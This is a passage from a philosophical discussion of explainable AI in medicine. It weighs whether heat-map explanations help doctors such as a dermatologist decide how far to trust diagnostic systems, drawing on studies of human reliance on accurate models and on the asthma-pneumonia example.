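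Buijsman objects on different grounds, arguing that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision about the patient. In one study he cites, people trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent of the time with a system that was itself right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. In another study, of 181 professional recruiters, those given a system with 85 percent accuracy made worse decisions than those given one with 75 percent accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort.

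These results show that people often make poor use of a good track record. They don't show that explanations would solve the problem, and the pneumonia study suggests that heat maps may not. Buijsman agrees that current explanations usually fall short, and recommends giving AI a different role, in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the system's hidden workings, even if it helped them. A dermatologist could meet this requirement if the system drew her attention to a lesion and she then based her diagnosis on what she saw there.

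### Whether explanations let a doctor check less

By Ferrario and Loi's standard, an explanation must justify checking the system less. A doctor's belief in the system must also result from its actual trustworthiness and be her reason for checking it less. Suppose she has read about excellent test results but leaves the system unchecked only because her employer forbids her to supervise it. She relies on the system but does not trust it in this sense.

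Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can produce such trust. Explanations do not measure how often a system is right, though established tests do. Studying an explanation is also a form of monitoring, so the dermatologist was checking the system more closely when she consulted the heat map.

One might object that developers use explanations to find faults before they release a system, and that this should reassure everyone afterwards. Ferrario and Loi reply that once the developers have repaired and retested the system, its accuracy should reassure users, however the faults were found.

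This reply works if the tests are varied enough. Only a test with pictures of wolves on grass would have exposed the husky classifier's flaw. Developers can learn from an explanation that marks the snow that they need to include such pictures, and the results of the new test are then better evidence than the explanation. But the patient or the doctor may have to use a system whose developers never ran the right test, and a strange explanation may then be the only warning they get.

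Ferrario and Loi think explanations have a better chance of supporting patients' trust in a doctor who uses AI. The patient has to rely on the doctor and the system together. If explanations help the doctor catch the system's mistakes, which requires that the doctor not trust it completely, the two together become more reliable and the patient has more reason to trust their diagnosis.

The evidence on whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system's output came with heat maps than without them. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The clinicians in the pneumonia study gained little from heat maps, and those in the first melanoma study showed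 no sign of becoming more selective. The pneumonia result may differ because that study's biased models were systematically wrong in a way that clinicians did not expect. An ordinary mistake about a lung lesion may be easier to spot once a heat map shows where to look.

### Whether a heat map reports a reason at all

Baum and colleagues want systems to give their reasons, which assumes that systems have reasons. In the philosophy of action, a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is what someone acted on, whether or not it was true or relevant. If a man eats spinach because he wrongly believes it is a good source of iron, that belief gives his motivating reason. Baum and colleagues extend this idea to machines by calling information a system's reason if it helped determine the output. They don't require the system to be aware of anything.

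Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this extension. Some philosophers think that motivating reasons are causes or dispositions in the agent. Graff argues that, on this view, it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a conclusion. Others think that giving someone's reasons means showing what made the decision look good from that person's point of view. This requires that the person have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that whoever gives the explanation be able to say why the reason seemed a good one. Neither the models nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. Graff therefore prefers to call the explanations causal, and warns that talk of reasons may lead people to rely on systems too much.

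The dispute is partly about words, since both sides can agree that certain pixels influenced the verdict. But the choice of word affects what the dermatologist expects. If a colleague said she had based her diagnosis on the edge of the photograph, the dermatologist could ask why that mattered, and the colleague might mention sun damage or admit a mistake. The dermatologist can't get such an answer from the heat map. The dermatologist may also assume that a system that "considers" a lesion's border does so the way a doctor would, which isn't guaranteed.

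Even if Graff is right, the wristwatch explanation can lower trust. A thermometer has no reasons for its reading, but someone who learns that it was hanging above a radiator will stop relying on that reading. Knowing what caused an output is enough to give evidence about its source. It may also be enough for Herbert, who needed only to learn that April's postcode had influenced her score. Graff's argument mainly counts against the idea that a person and a system can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons, as two doctors might.

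*Justifiability and AI*, which also uses the distinction between motivating and normative reasons, argues that an algorithm should be justifiable, and treats this as a different goal from making it explainable. The dermatologist would then focus less on what influenced the system and more on whether good reasons support its verdict, which she could investigate by examining the lesion again.

A separate criticism is that the explanations are inaccurate even as descriptions of causes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation produced after the fact must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model, which would then be unnecessary. Critics also cite a study in which such methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

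Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful, just as scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. Holm and Peters make the same point with the ideal gas law and frictionless planes. In one experiment, explanations made people better at predicting how changing a system's input would change its output. A doctor who can make such predictions knows something about what the output depends on. This defence mostly concerns evidence about the source. Hatherley and colleagues also think that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, particularly when combined with information about the system's training and reliability.

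They are probably right that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect, but their defence depends on how well the explanation approximates the system in the case at hand. The gas law is useful because physicists know when it fails, whereas the dermatologist has one heat map and no way of knowing whether it is a good approximation for this picture.

Hatherley and colleagues also compare the explanations with those of human experts, who often fail to describe how they actually reached a judgement. But they acknowledge that insincere reasons are a problem. A manager may say he is rejecting a project for lack of money when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but he would still refuse if the money arrived. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation can cite a good feature and still mislead a doctor about what would change the system's output.

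### Features that predict well for unknown reasons

The dermatologist's knowledge could also mislead her. Theunissen and Browning note that these systems can find very subtle relationships that no doctor would think to look for. If she rejects every verdict that rests on an unfamiliar feature, she will sometimes reject good advice, and she will favour systems that share her mistakes.

This can happen with the invented numbers from earlier. If she is right 80 percent of the time and judges systems by how often they agree with her, a system that is right 90 percent of the time will seem to be right only 74 percent of the time. A perfect system would score 80 percent, and one that made all the same mistakes she did would score 100. The clinicians in the first melanoma study gave much higher trust ratings when the system agreed with them.

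The best-known medical example of a surprising feature comes from a pneumonia study by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues. As Theunissen and Browning recount, a model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors thought this must be wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The usual explanation is that hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk.

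The doctors' suspicion was useful here, even though asthma did predict survival. The model was right that asthmatics who received the usual treatment were less likely to die, but it would have been dangerous to conclude that an asthmatic could safely go home. Asthma was evidence for the first claim but not the second, and an accuracy test on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed the difference. A doctor who might have sent the patient home on the low risk score alone would have had a reason to stop on seeing that the score rested on asthma.

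The example therefore gives poor support to the view that doctors should accept strange features because they predict well. A stronger example would be a feature that experts dismissed but that later improved patients' health when doctors acted on it. The drugs that work for unknown reasons come close, because randomised trials show that taking them makes patients do better, and not only that the patients who took them did better. Advocates of tested reliability can reply that AI needs the same kind of test. A trial comparing patients whose doctors followed the pneumonia model with patients whose doctors did not would have revealed the harm to asthmatics, if it had included enough of them. London argues this way, asking for evidence of a system's practical benefit and not only of its accuracy.

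Those who favour explanations can reply that judging a system by the features it cites doesn't have to mean judging it by familiar ones. In Baum and colleagues' second story, the system has detected that applicants with April's qualifications soon leave. Herbert did not know this, but once he learns of it he can understand why it matters and check it against the company's records. An explanation can teach the recipient something as well as let her test the system against what she already believes. But she can learn from it only if it describes the pattern in terms she understands. Bodlović and colleagues mention a diagnosis of anaemia based on a traffic accident twenty years ago, which would leave her with nothing to check.

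Pixels far from the lesion might fall into either category. They might show a wristwatch or a ruler, or they might show brown spots like those that influenced some of DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers. Such spots could be relevant because they can reflect age and sun exposure, which affect the risk of skin cancer. The dermatologist in Ferrario and Loi's example concludes that distant pixels cannot be relevant to the diagnosis, but she should first look at what they show.

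If she still can't tell whether the feature is relevant, she can order a biopsy rather than choose between the system's record and her own knowledge. If she thinks the lesion is cancerous, she will want a biopsy whatever the system's output. If she thinks it is harmless but a system with an excellent record classifies it as cancerous, a strange heat map is hardly a good enough reason to skip the biopsy. The philosophical dispute matters more where no such test is available, as in the choice between treatments for breast cancer. There the doctor has to decide how much weight to give a recommendation she can neither explain nor check, and discuss that decision with the patient.
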